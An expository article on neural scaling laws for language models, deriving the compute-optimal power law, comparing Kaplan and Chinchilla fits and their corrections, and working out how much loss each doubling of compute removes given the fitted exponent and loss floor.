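# Returns to additional compute under power-law loss curves: what the exponent implies for each doubling, and how it depends on the spectrum of the data

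## Loss, compute and the fitted power law

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's prediction error to the network's size, the amount of training data and the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Researchers find such formulas by training many small models and fitting a curve to their errors. Developers then use the curve to plan models that are too expensive to train twice. For language models the curve is close to a power law, so multiplying the computation by a fixed factor shrinks the error above some floor by another fixed factor. The exponent of the power law determines that second factor.

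### Loss and compute

The error in question is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. In an example from *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), the model reads "I really like" and assigns a probability to the next token, "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, averaged over all tokens in the text, and its unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 nats to the sum, a token at one tenth adds 2.30, and a token the model was certain of adds nothing. A loss of 2 nats means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 13.5% on (geometric) average.

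The text has to be new to the model, or the loss would partly measure memorization. Comparing two losses also requires the same text, tokenized the same way, because a different vocabulary rescales the loss.

Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the usual estimate. Let N be the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D the number of training tokens. To process one token the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much again, or 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, and

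C ≈ 6ND.

The estimate leaves out the compute that grows with context length, but this part is small for wide models with short contexts. By this estimate, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

### Straight lines and the floor

Suppose the loss falls as L = K·C^(−α), with K and α constant. Taking logarithms gives log L = log K − α·log C. On log-log axes, where equal distances stand for equal factors, the loss curve is a straight line with slope −α. Kaplan and colleagues found such lines for parameters, data and compute, with trends spanning more than six orders of magnitude.

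Such a line can't continue forever, because it heads for a loss of zero and no model can predict text perfectly. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) give the example of the first token of a sequence, where a model can do no better than know how often each token comes first. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their own data, but they accepted that one must come and guessed where. Their trends for compute and data contradict each other beyond a budget of very roughly 10^24 FLOP, at a loss near 1.7 nats. They suggested that this loss might be close to the entropy of the text, the part no model can predict.

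The standard remedy is to add a floor, E:

L = E + K·C^(−α).

With a floor E in the loss, log(L − E), the logarithm of the reducible loss, falls in a straight line against log C, while log L bends and flattens. The slope of log L against log C is −α·(L − E)/L, which is −α times the share of the loss that is still reducible. If the floor makes up three quarters of the loss, log L falls a quarter as fast as log(L − E). A fit without a floor therefore gives too small an exponent, which is part of the reason Kaplan and colleagues reported a compute exponent near 0.05, while later fits with a floor give 0.15 to 0.18.

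The floor E has to be inferred from how the measured losses bend, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, warns that an error in E can distort the exponent. Setting E too high makes the remaining loss appear to fall faster than it does, and setting it too low has the opposite effect. The same work recommends testing the fit on larger held-out runs and checking the residuals for patterns. It adds that a good fit summarises one regime and does not by itself identify the mechanism behind it.

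### The compute-optimal curve

The loss depends on more than the total compute, since the same budget can pay for a large model with little data or a small model with a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the form that most later work uses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α_N + B/D^α_D.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor of the text. The term with N is the penalty for having a model of finite size, even a perfectly trained one, and the term with D is the penalty for training it on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. A, B and the two exponents are fitted constants. (The literature usually writes α and β for the exponents; here α on its own always means the compute exponent.)

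The compute-optimal curve is the lowest loss that this law allows at each budget. To find it, fix C and use C = 6ND to eliminate the data, so that D = C/(6N):

L = E + A·N^(−α_N) + B·(6N/C)^α_D.

A larger N shrinks the middle term and raises the last one, because a larger model leaves less compute for data. At the best N the two effects cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, and multiplying through by N, gives

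α_N·A/N^α_N = α_D·B/D^α_D.

So at the optimum the two penalties stand in a fixed ratio, whatever the budget, and the penalty with the smaller exponent is the larger of the two. Solving for N and then for D gives

N_opt = G·(C/6)^(α_D/(α_N + α_D)) and D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α_N/(α_N + α_D)),

where G = (α_N·A/(α_D·B))^(1/(α_N + α_D)). The last step is to put these back into the law. The model-size penalty A/N^α_N becomes a constant times C raised to −α_N·α_D/(α_N + α_D). The data penalty has the same power of C, as it must if the ratio is fixed. The two add up to a single power law,

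L_opt(C) = E + K·C^(−α), with α = α_N·α_D/(α_N + α_D).

Equivalently, 1/α = 1/α_N + 1/α_D. The compute exponent α is always smaller than both α_N and α_D, and is half their value when they are equal, because extra compute has to cover growth in both parameters and data. If the exponents are equal, a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times the parameters and ten times the data. A very large α_N would not help much if α_D stayed small, because α would still be below α_D.

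Not every model sits on this curve. Developers often train small production models on far more data than is optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. The largest models in a family tend to be closer to the curve. Moderate departures from the best model size also require fairly little extra compute. Kaplan and colleagues estimated from their own fits that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

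### Two sweeps and two recommendations

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. The training data was WebText2, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Nearly all runs used the same batch size and the same long learning-rate schedule, in which the size of each adjustment to the parameters rose over a warmup of 3,000 steps and then decayed slowly. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer following this result would make the model more than five times larger and use not quite twice as many tokens. Several large models of the next two years followed that pattern. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each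 trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. They estimated the best allocation in three ways:

- Approach 1 took the training curves of models of fixed size and picked out the lowest loss that any of them reached at each level of compute.
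- Approach 2 fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of different sizes at each, and fitted a parabola to the losses to find the bottom of the valley.
- Approach 3 fitted the two-term law to all the final losses at once.

The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and tokens should each roughly triple when compute grows tenfold. The team tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of test texts, and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The team acknowledged that this was only one comparison at large scale, but the result changed how the field trained its models.

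### What later work corrected

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to Kaplan's fixed learning-rate schedule, which made short runs look worse than they needed to, but this explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 900 training runs, starting close to Kaplan's setup and correcting one thing at a time. On RefinedWeb, a large web-text dataset, the starting setup gave a model-size exponent of 0.84. (Kaplan's own raw figure was 0.88, before an adjustment for batch size lowered it to 0.73.) Counting the operations in the model's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warmup, which for the smallest models had lasted longer than an entire optimal run, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate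 decay to each run, the correction that Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation implied, lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size, learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size, without any learning-rate decay, then brought it to 0.50.

Porian and colleagues found that learning-rate decay lowered the loss curve substantially, including at larger budgets, even though it hardly changed the best split between parameters and data. They also found that a power law with a floor extrapolated well only after they had tuned the optimizer. A poorly tuned sweep can therefore bend the loss curve in ways unrelated to scale.

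Pearce and Song reached a similar diagnosis almost entirely by algebra. They took the law fitted to the Chinchilla data, rewrote it in terms of non-embedding parameters, and generated artificial training curves over Kaplan's range of model sizes. A power law fitted to these curves had a model-size exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, although the underlying law implied about 0.5. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but they are half the total in a model with around ten million non-embedding parameters. Excluding them makes the relationship depart from a power law in small models, so a power law fitted there has the wrong exponent.

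Chinchilla's published fit also had errors. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by the research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 data points from a published figure and repeated Approach 3. The original constants fitted these points badly because they had been rounded in the published text and because the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. The original team confirmed that the program had stopped early. The published constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The correction also raised the estimated loss floor from 1.69 to 1.82 nats.

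With the corrected constants, the formulas above put the optimum for Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP at about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to what DeepMind built. The predicted loss is 1.97 nats, of which 1.82 is the floor, E, and about 0.08 each comes from the finite model and the finite data. Because the floor is more than nine tenths of the loss at this scale, a small relative error in E produces a large relative error in the estimate of how much further the loss can fall.

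Other checks have been more favorable to Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reported parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula, but that this barely affects the fit or the 20-to-1 ratio. If every count is off by the same percentage, only the fitted constant A changes. If every count is off by the same number of parameters, the effect is more serious because the fitted exponent changes, much as it did when Kaplan left out the embeddings.

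Approach 2, the most widely used of the three, has a subtler flaw. It fits a parabola to the valley in the loss, which is not a true parabola. If α_N and α_D are equal, the valley is symmetric, and a parabola fitted to model sizes centred on the bottom still finds the minimum. If they differ, one side is steeper and the fitted minimum shifts. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the method then misplaces the optimum even on artificial data without noise. In the ideal case the error shifts every estimate by the same factor and leaves the allocation exponent unchanged, but real sweeps are less regular. When Czech and colleagues refitted the published data for Meta's Llama 3, Approach 2 overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60% compared with a direct fit of the law. That error wasted 6.5% of the training budget, which is another sign of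 how shallow the valley is.

The two-term law may be too simple, since it assumes that the penalty for a small model does not depend on the amount of data. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with a coupling between N and D like the one Kaplan and colleagues used. On one large grid of training runs, this cut the error of extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds, though it made little difference to the farthest extrapolations. Coupling N and D need not change the formula for α. Minimising Kaplan's coupled law, L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D, where N_c and D_c are constants, under C = 6ND also gives α = α_N·α_D/(α_N + α_D).

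## What one doubling of compute buys

The exponent α is hard to interpret on its own, but it converts easily into the value of a doubling of compute. Let R stand for the reducible loss, so that R(C) = K·C^(−α). Doubling the compute changes it by the factor

R(2C)/R(C) = K·(2C)^(−α) / (K·C^(−α)) = 2^(−α).

Both K and C cancel, so the factor is the same for a small experiment and for the largest run in the world, as long as both lie on the same curve. A doubling leaves the share 2^(−α) of the reducible loss and removes the rest. The gain per doubling is therefore

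1 − 2^(−α).

Kaplan and colleagues stated the rule this way for model size. Their exponent was 0.076, so doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. When the exponent α is small, each doubling reduces the loss by a fraction close to α ln 2, or 0.69α. An exponent of 0.1, for example, gives a reduction of a little under 7%.

### From one doubling to a halving

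After n doublings of compute, a fraction 2^(−nα) of the reducible loss remains. This is one half when nα = 1, so halving the reducible loss takes 1/α doublings, or 2^(1/α) times the compute. Removing 90% of it takes 10^(1/α) times the compute.

Three values of α are useful reference points, although researchers still dispute the measured ones. Kaplan and colleagues found 0.05 in a fit without a loss floor. Hoffmann and colleagues published exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, which combine to give 0.34 × 0.28/0.62 = 0.154. Liu and Gore derived 1/6 from a theory of how language models learn in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026).

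| α | Gain per doubling | Gain per tenfold increase | Doublings to halve R | Compute to halve R | Compute to remove 90% of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.4% | 10.9% | 20 | about 1,000,000× | 10^20× |
| 0.154 | 10.1% | 29.9% | 6.5 | about 90× | about 3,100,000× |
| 1/6 | 10.9% | 31.9% | 6 | 64× | 1,000,000× |

The compute needed to halve the loss is much more sensitive to α than the gain per doubling is. As α rises from 0.154 to 1/6, the gain per doubling increases by less than one percentage point, but the compute needed to halve the loss falls by almost a third.

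In Liu and Gore's theory, the reducible loss is the sum of three penalties. The penalty for limited training falls as D^(−1/3), where D is the number of training tokens. The other two fall in inverse proportion to the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) and its depth (the number of layers). The parameter count is roughly 12 × width² × depth, so a model that keeps its proportions has to grow eightfold to become twice as wide and twice as deep. Twice the compute is best spent on 41% more parameters and 41% more tokens. The extra parameters make the model only 12% wider and 12% deeper. Each of the three penalties then shrinks by a factor of 1.12, or 10.9%. At the optimum the penalties for data, width and depth are in the ratio 3:2:1, so half the gain comes from the additional data, a third from the width and a sixth from the depth.

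### Proportional, absolute and per-FLOP returns

People who argue about "diminishing returns" to compute often have different quantities in mind, and a power law treats these quantities differently.

Each doubling of compute removes the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−α), of the remaining reducible loss.

Doubling compute from C to 2C lowers the loss by (1 − 2^(−α))·K·C^(−α) nats. This absolute gain is 2^(−α) times the gain from the previous doubling, because each doubling removes the same fraction of a smaller reducible loss.

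The reduction in loss per extra FLOP is −dL/dC = α·K·C^(−α−1). Each doubling of compute multiplies it by 2^(−1−α), which is 0.45 when α = 0.154. It falls by more than half because each doubling removes about 10% fewer nats than the one before and takes twice as many additional FLOPs.

The next table shows all of these along the compute-optimal curve calculated from the published Chinchilla constants. The rows for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP extrapolate beyond the training runs used for the fit, so they only illustrate the formula.

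| Compute before the doubling (FLOP) | Reducible loss (nats) | Share of it removed | Nats removed | Share of total loss removed | Nats removed per extra 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.91 | 10.1% | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.092 |
| 10^22 | 0.45 | 10.1% | 0.045 | 2.1% | 0.00045 |
| 10^24 | 0.22 | 10.1% | 0.022 | 1.2% | 0.0000022 |
| 10^26 | 0.11 | 10.1% | 0.011 | 0.6% | 0.000000011 |

The column of constant shares supports the claim that scaling works as well as ever. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the law as a straight line on log-log axes, and a straight line shows no sign of a plateau. The column of nats removed supports a more cautious reading. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls α the "return-to-scale exponent" and points out that when it is small, large multiplicative increases in compute can bring only modest additive reductions in loss. The last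 column supports the most pessimistic reading, since companies pay for operations rather than doublings. The philosopher Toby Ord's argument that the scaling laws are a poor bargain, summarised in *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, fits this reading.

All of these descriptions fit the same curve, so none of them is evidence against the others. A scaling law predicts that the absolute gain will shrink, so a shrinking absolute gain doesn't show that the law is breaking down. If the law were breaking down, the proportional gain would fall, and detecting that requires a good estimate of the floor.

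An observer also needs to know the compute. Raschka's headline that pretraining is "not plateauing" rests on losses that OpenAI published for its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and the chart plots them against dates. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the same data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Those are rates per year, and for small steps

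fall in loss per year ≈ 0.69 × α × reducible loss × doublings per year,

where the doublings include better methods as well as more operations. A sevenfold acceleration could therefore come from seven times as many doublings a year, with no change in what each doubling buys. The dates alone can't separate the two.

### What the floor does to the gain

Percentages of the reducible loss sound larger than they are if a reader takes them for percentages of the whole. The published Chinchilla law makes the difference easy to work out:

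L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

At Chinchilla's own scale of 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, finite model size adds 0.083 nats to the loss and finite data adds 0.163. The reducible loss is thus about 0.25 nats out of a total of 1.94. Doubling compute removes 10.1% of the reducible loss, which is 0.025 nats, or 1.3% of the total. Halving the reducible loss would take 90 times the compute and lower the total by only about 6%, and even unlimited compute could not lower the total by more than 13%.

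(Strictly, Chinchilla sits a little off the compute-optimal curve of this fit. Hoffmann and colleagues projected from it that the best model for the budget would have about 40 billion parameters. The difference hardly matters here, since on the curve the reducible loss would be 0.24 nats.)

These figures assume that the developer divides the extra compute sensibly between parameters and tokens. Doubling only the parameters would remove 0.018 nats, and even an infinitely large model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens would remove 0.083 nats, a third of the reducible loss. Doubling only the tokens would remove 0.029 nats, slightly more than the curve gives for a balanced doubling, because the published constants imply that Chinchilla had too little data for its size.

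With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a doubling reduces loss by less. Their higher floor, 1.82 nats, leaves only about 0.16 nats of reducible loss. The corrected α is also higher, so each doubling removes a larger share of the reducible loss, 11.6%, but the reduction is still smaller, at about 0.018 nats, or 0.9% of the total loss. With these constants, using the extra compute entirely for parameters or entirely for tokens gives nearly the same result, as it should for a model close to the optimum. The two fits use runs from the same study and agree on Chinchilla's loss to within 0.04 nats, but their estimates of how much the next doubling reduces loss differ by more than a quarter.

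The floor also complicates comparisons between exponents. Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 is much smaller than Chinchilla's 0.154, but it applies to the entire loss, so Kaplan's law predicts that every doubling will remove 3.4% of the total, indefinitely. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* compares the two laws as functions of compute, with Chinchilla's curve flattening toward 1.69 nats while Kaplan's keeps falling. The two laws predict that a doubling removes the same share of total loss at a budget of about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which was within reach of Kaplan's own runs. Chinchilla's law predicts a larger share below that budget and a smaller one above it. At Chinchilla's budget, Kaplan's law predicts a 3.4% reduction in total loss per doubling and Chinchilla's predicts 1.3%, so developers can infer little about the improvement they will see from an exponent quoted without its floor.

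### When the steeper curve gains less

Even when two curves have the same floor, the steeper one doesn't always gain more nats from a doubling. Suppose two curves each have 1 nat of reducible loss at C = 1, where C is compute in multiples of some starting budget. If their exponents are 0.1 and 0.2, their reducible losses are C^(−0.1) and C^(−0.2). Each doubling then removes 6.7% of the reducible loss on the shallow curve and 12.9% on the steep one, at every scale. The steep curve gains more from the first doubling, 0.129 nats compared with 0.067.

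But the steep curve also uses up its reducible loss sooner, and a larger share of a smaller remainder can be less. The absolute gains are equal when

0.0670·C^(−0.1) = 0.1294·C^(−0.2), or C^0.1 = 1.933,

which gives C ≈ 730, between nine and ten doublings from the start. At that point the shallow curve has 0.52 nats left and the steep one 0.27, and the next doubling removes about 0.035 nats from either. After that the shallow curve gains more. By a millionfold increase it gains 0.017 nats per doubling, about twice as much as the steep curve's 0.008.

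The shallow curve still has the higher loss at every budget above the starting one. The gap in nats is widest at C = 1,024, where the curves stand at 0.50 and 0.25, and then narrows slowly as both approach the floor. The steep curve's advantage in compute keeps growing, because the shallow curve needs C² to reach the loss that the steep one reaches at C. The shallow curve therefore needs a thousand times as much compute to match the steep one at a thousand times the starting budget, and a million times as much at a million times the starting budget.

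The position of the crossover depends on where the curves start. If the steep curve began with only half a nat of reducible loss, it would gain slightly less than the shallow one starting with the first doubling (0.065 nats against 0.067). A dataset on which the loss drops by more nats per doubling may therefore have more reducible loss left rather than a larger exponent.

### Logical compute and the price of a doubling

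The curve can also be read in the other direction, from a target loss to its cost. Solving L = E + K·C^(−α) for C gives

C = [K/(L − E)]^(1/α).

With 1/α around 6.5, the compute needed for each further reduction in loss rises steeply near the floor. On the published Chinchilla curve, a model with Chinchilla's compute budget would have a loss of 1.93 nats. Lowering that by 0.05 nats takes about 4.6 times the compute. The next three reductions of 0.05 nats, which bring the loss to 1.73, multiply the compute by a further 7, 18 and nearly 200 in turn.

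What such factors mean in electricity or money depends on how cheaply a developer can carry out the operations. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, separates the two questions. He proposes to read C as "logical compute", the work that a plain reference version of the model would require, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token and all the arithmetic has the same precision. The physical burden is then

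energy = logical compute / efficiency,

where energy is power multiplied by time, and efficiency is the number of logical FLOP that the developer gets from each joule. Lu breaks efficiency down, roughly, into contributions from the chips, the number format (arithmetic with fewer digits is cheaper), the architecture and the surrounding systems, such as scheduling and communication between chips. He prefers joules to the industry's usual measure, which compares a system's speed with the chip maker's advertised peak, because the advertised peak depends on the number format and on test conditions.

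If compute means logical compute, more efficient chips or arithmetic change the energy needed for each doubling but not the gain from it. At constant efficiency, a run with twice the logical compute needs twice the energy. If efficiency has doubled since the previous run, the new run needs the same energy as the previous one.

Lu (2025) works through an example using Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Training the 405-billion-parameter model took about 30.8 million GPU-hours on 16,000 chips, which he converts to an average of 3.5 megawatts over a full year. If α = 0.154 applied to that model, halving its reducible loss would take 90 times the logical compute, or about six and a half doublings. At unchanged efficiency, this would require an average of about 315 megawatts for a year. An eightfold improvement in efficiency would offset the energy increase from three of those doublings, reducing the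 average to about 40 megawatts.

Lu also turns this into an equation for progress over time. Suppose that a developer spends the same physical resources every year, that efficiency doubles r times a year, and that logical compute accumulates from year to year. If the starting stock is one year's worth, then after t years the remaining share of the reducible loss is

[1 + (2^(rt) − 1)/(r·ln 2)]^(−α).

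At α = 0.154, halving the reducible loss takes 89 years with no efficiency gains, and 10 years if efficiency doubles every two years, the pace usually associated with Moore's law for transistors. Lu also considers two faster rates. At 0.75 doublings a year, the halving takes 7.4 years. This rate comes from an estimate that the algorithms for a fixed image-recognition task doubled in efficiency every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. At 4.1 doublings a year, it takes just under 2 years. This rate comes from a 280-fold fall over two years in the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 on the MMLU exam questions. Lu's own plot uses a smaller exponent, 0.063, which raises the time at 0.75 doublings a year to about 20 years.

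These times are illustrative. Lu warns that the two historical rates are not directly comparable, and neither measures logical FLOP per joule in training. The image-recognition figure measures the reduction in operations needed to reach the same accuracy as algorithms improve, and the other is a price for using models, not for training them. The assumption that compute accumulates is also optimistic, since a new model benefits from last year's operations only if its developer builds on an older model. If every run starts from scratch, a halving takes 1/(αr) years, or 8.7 years at the 0.75 rate, and it never happens without efficiency gains or a larger budget.

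*The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025), an earlier version of the argument, applied an exponent of 0.048 to the whole loss and calculated that, without efficiency gains, cutting it to 0.68 of its starting value would take about 3,000 times the hardware or training time. With Chinchilla's published floor, no amount of compute could cut the total loss by 32% from 1.94 nats, but a 32% cut in the reducible loss, the part above the floor, would take about 12 times the compute at α = 0.154. The 2026 paper applies its equation to the reducible loss, which is more defensible.

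Using logical compute can make a test of the power law circular. Mixture-of-experts models save operations by using only some of their parameters for each token. If such a model matches a dense model's loss with a quarter of the operations, Lu would credit it with the dense model's full logical compute and count the saving as efficiency, which keeps the curve in place. But if the only way to find the matching dense model is to look up the loss on the curve, the sparse model lies on the curve by definition, and its loss can't be used to test the law. Testing the law requires counting operations in a way that doesn't depend on the loss.

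Efficiency may also depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many algorithmic improvements help little or not at all in small runs and more in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. Each doubling of actual operations would then give a developer both the extra operations and higher efficiency. If this factor grew smoothly between the two budgets, a gain of 10.1% per doubling of logical compute would become about 11.2% per doubling of actual operations.

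## How well the exponent is known

Published values of the compute exponent α range from about 0.03 to above 0.2. Most of that spread comes from the choice of formula rather than from differences between the models. To get a usable gain per doubling from α, a reader also needs the loss floor, the range of compute it was fitted over, and the fitting method.

### The first three estimates

Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.050 in 2020. They fitted a pure power law, with no floor, over eight orders of magnitude of compute, using datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Their compute figure leaves out the embeddings. It is also an estimate of the least compute that would have reached each loss, at a much smaller batch size than they used. As a cross-check, they combined their exponents for model size (0.076), batch size (0.21) and number of training steps (0.76):

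1/(1/0.076 + 1/0.21 + 1/0.76) = 0.052.

This agrees well with the direct fit, but it can't show whether a floor exists, because none of the three component fits has one.

The value of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues follows from their two-term law. The fixed budgets in their Approach 2 ran from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. Later studies have often confirmed the advice of Hoffmann and colleagues to grow parameters and tokens together, but this provides little information about α, because the best split is even whenever α_N and α_D are equal, whether both are 0.1 or both are 0.4. Approach 2, which Czech and colleagues criticized, estimates only this split.

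Besiroglu and colleagues obtained exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data from the same DeepMind runs, which combine to give α = 0.178. They had to read each loss from the color of a dot, on a scale with 256 shades, so their losses are accurate to about 0.01 nats. They also left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar compute.

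Each exponent has a standard error of 0.02. The standard error of α is about 0.007 if the two errors are independent and 0.010 if they move together. The second figure is probably more accurate, because raising the floor tends to raise both exponents. It gives a 95% range for α of roughly 0.16 to 0.20.

The original paper put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. The cause was again the fitting program, which stopped early on the resampled data too because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The estimates therefore hardly moved from their starting values and looked far more certain than they were.

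The individual constants are less certain than the curve they describe. In the corrected fit, the data penalty is B/D^α_D, where B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293 (62%). Raising α_D by its standard error of 0.02 divides the penalty at 10^11 tokens by 1.66, and raising B by 66% cancels this exactly. Many pairs of B and α_D therefore predict nearly the same losses over the range of the data.

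### Why the floor and the exponent trade off

The estimates of E and α also depend on each other. For L = E + K·C^(−α), the slope of the loss against ln C is −α·(L − E). Runs near a single compute budget can determine the loss and the slope, but these fix only the product of α and the reducible loss, L − E. A higher E leaves less reducible loss, so α has to be larger to produce the same slope.

Only the curvature of the loss curve can separate α from E. The second derivative of loss with respect to ln C is α²·(L − E), and dividing it by the magnitude of the slope, α·(L − E), gives α. But a second derivative is much harder to measure than a slope, and estimating it requires precise loss measurements over a wide range of compute.

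Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, trained models of 46 million to 2.6 billion parameters on FineWeb, a public dataset of web text, with 20 tokens per parameter. Counting compute without embeddings, they fitted the same runs in two ways and found an exponent of 0.044 with no loss floor and 0.065 with a fitted floor of about 0.98 nats.

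They then counted the embeddings as well and repeated the fit with different upper limits on the floor. The exponent ranged from 0.048 to 0.074. The two extreme fits, with C in petaflop-hours (3.6 × 10^18 FLOP each), are

L = 0.013 + 3.20·C^(−0.048) and L = 1.046 + 2.16·C^(−0.074).

The next table gives the loss that each formula predicts. The experiments reached about 200 petaflop-hours, so the last two rows are extrapolations.

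| Compute (petaflop-hours) | Loss with floor 0.013 | Loss with floor 1.046 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.59 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| 10 | 2.88 | 2.87 |
| 100 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 10^6 | 1.66 | 1.82 |
| 10^8 | 1.33 | 1.60 |

The second formula's exponent is 54% larger than the first's, yet the two curves stay within about 0.02 nats of each other from 0.1 to 100 petaflop-hours. They also give nearly the same gain for the next doubling. Doubling compute from 100 petaflop-hours removes 3.3% of a reducible loss of 2.57 nats under the first formula, or 0.084 nats, and 5.0% of 1.54 nats under the second, or 0.077 nats. An uncertain exponent therefore adds little error to a forecast one or two doublings ahead, provided that the floor and the exponent come from the same fit.

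Some of this spread may come from the fitting program. When Ferbach and colleagues capped the floor at 1.00, the program returned a floor of 0.37, although the least restricted fit had given 1.046. A search that fully minimized the error would normally have returned 1.00.

Leaving out the floor matters just as much for the component exponents. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted loss against model size for six models from Pythia, a public family of language models. Dropping the floor nearly halved the exponent and increased the mean squared error almost tenfold. They also warn against subtracting an assumed floor and fitting a straight line to the logarithms, because the result depends on knowing the floor extremely accurately.

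### Fits from 2025 and 2026

Most of the next table comes from Ferbach and colleagues' survey of exponents in the literature. Besides the early fits, it covers OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, the models of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, and the tuned sweep by Porian and colleagues. The 2025 entries come from studies of DiLoCo (a method of distributed training), CompleteP (a rule for setting up networks of different depths), Gemstones (a suite of models with varied widths and depths) and Muon (an optimizer). An asterisk marks values that Ferbach and colleagues extracted from published plots or tables.

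| Training runs | Largest budget (FLOP) | α without a floor | α with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText2 models, 2020 | 2 × 10^21 | 0.050 | |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.048 | |
| Chinchilla sweep, 2022 | 3 × 10^21 | 0.05 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | over 3.6 × 10^24 | 0.067* | 0.120* |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | 4.5 × 10^23 | 0.048* | |
| Porian's sweep, 2024 | 1 × 10^20 | 0.050* | |
| DiLoCo, 2025 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 0.048 | |
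| CompleteP, 2025 | 1 × 10^21 | 0.051 to 0.056 | |
| Gemstones, 2025 | 2 × 10^22 | | 0.052* |
| Muon, 2025 | 1.7 × 10^20 | 0.049 to 0.051* | |
| FineWeb models, 2026 | about 10^21 | 0.043 to 0.048 | 0.065 to 0.074 |

The column without a floor looks like a constant of nature, with nearly every value close to 0.05. But a curve with a floor can produce such values too. On the published Chinchilla curve, the slope of log L against log C is −0.080 at 10^18 FLOP, −0.054 at 10^20 and −0.032 at 10^22. A straight line through runs in that region will have a slope near −0.05, so part of the agreement reflects the budgets at which research groups can afford many runs. The column with a floor varies much more. (The Gemstones entry is odd, since the survey lists it as a fit with a floor but its value resembles the others without one.)

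The GPT-4 entry covers the widest range of compute, about ten orders of magnitude. Adding a floor of 0.92 bits per word raised the exponent from 0.067 to 0.120 and the R² (the share of the variation in loss that the curve accounts for) from about 0.96 to 0.9999. OpenAI had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve of this form to models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. This is good evidence for a power law with a floor, although the loss was measured on OpenAI's own code and other text may have a different exponent.

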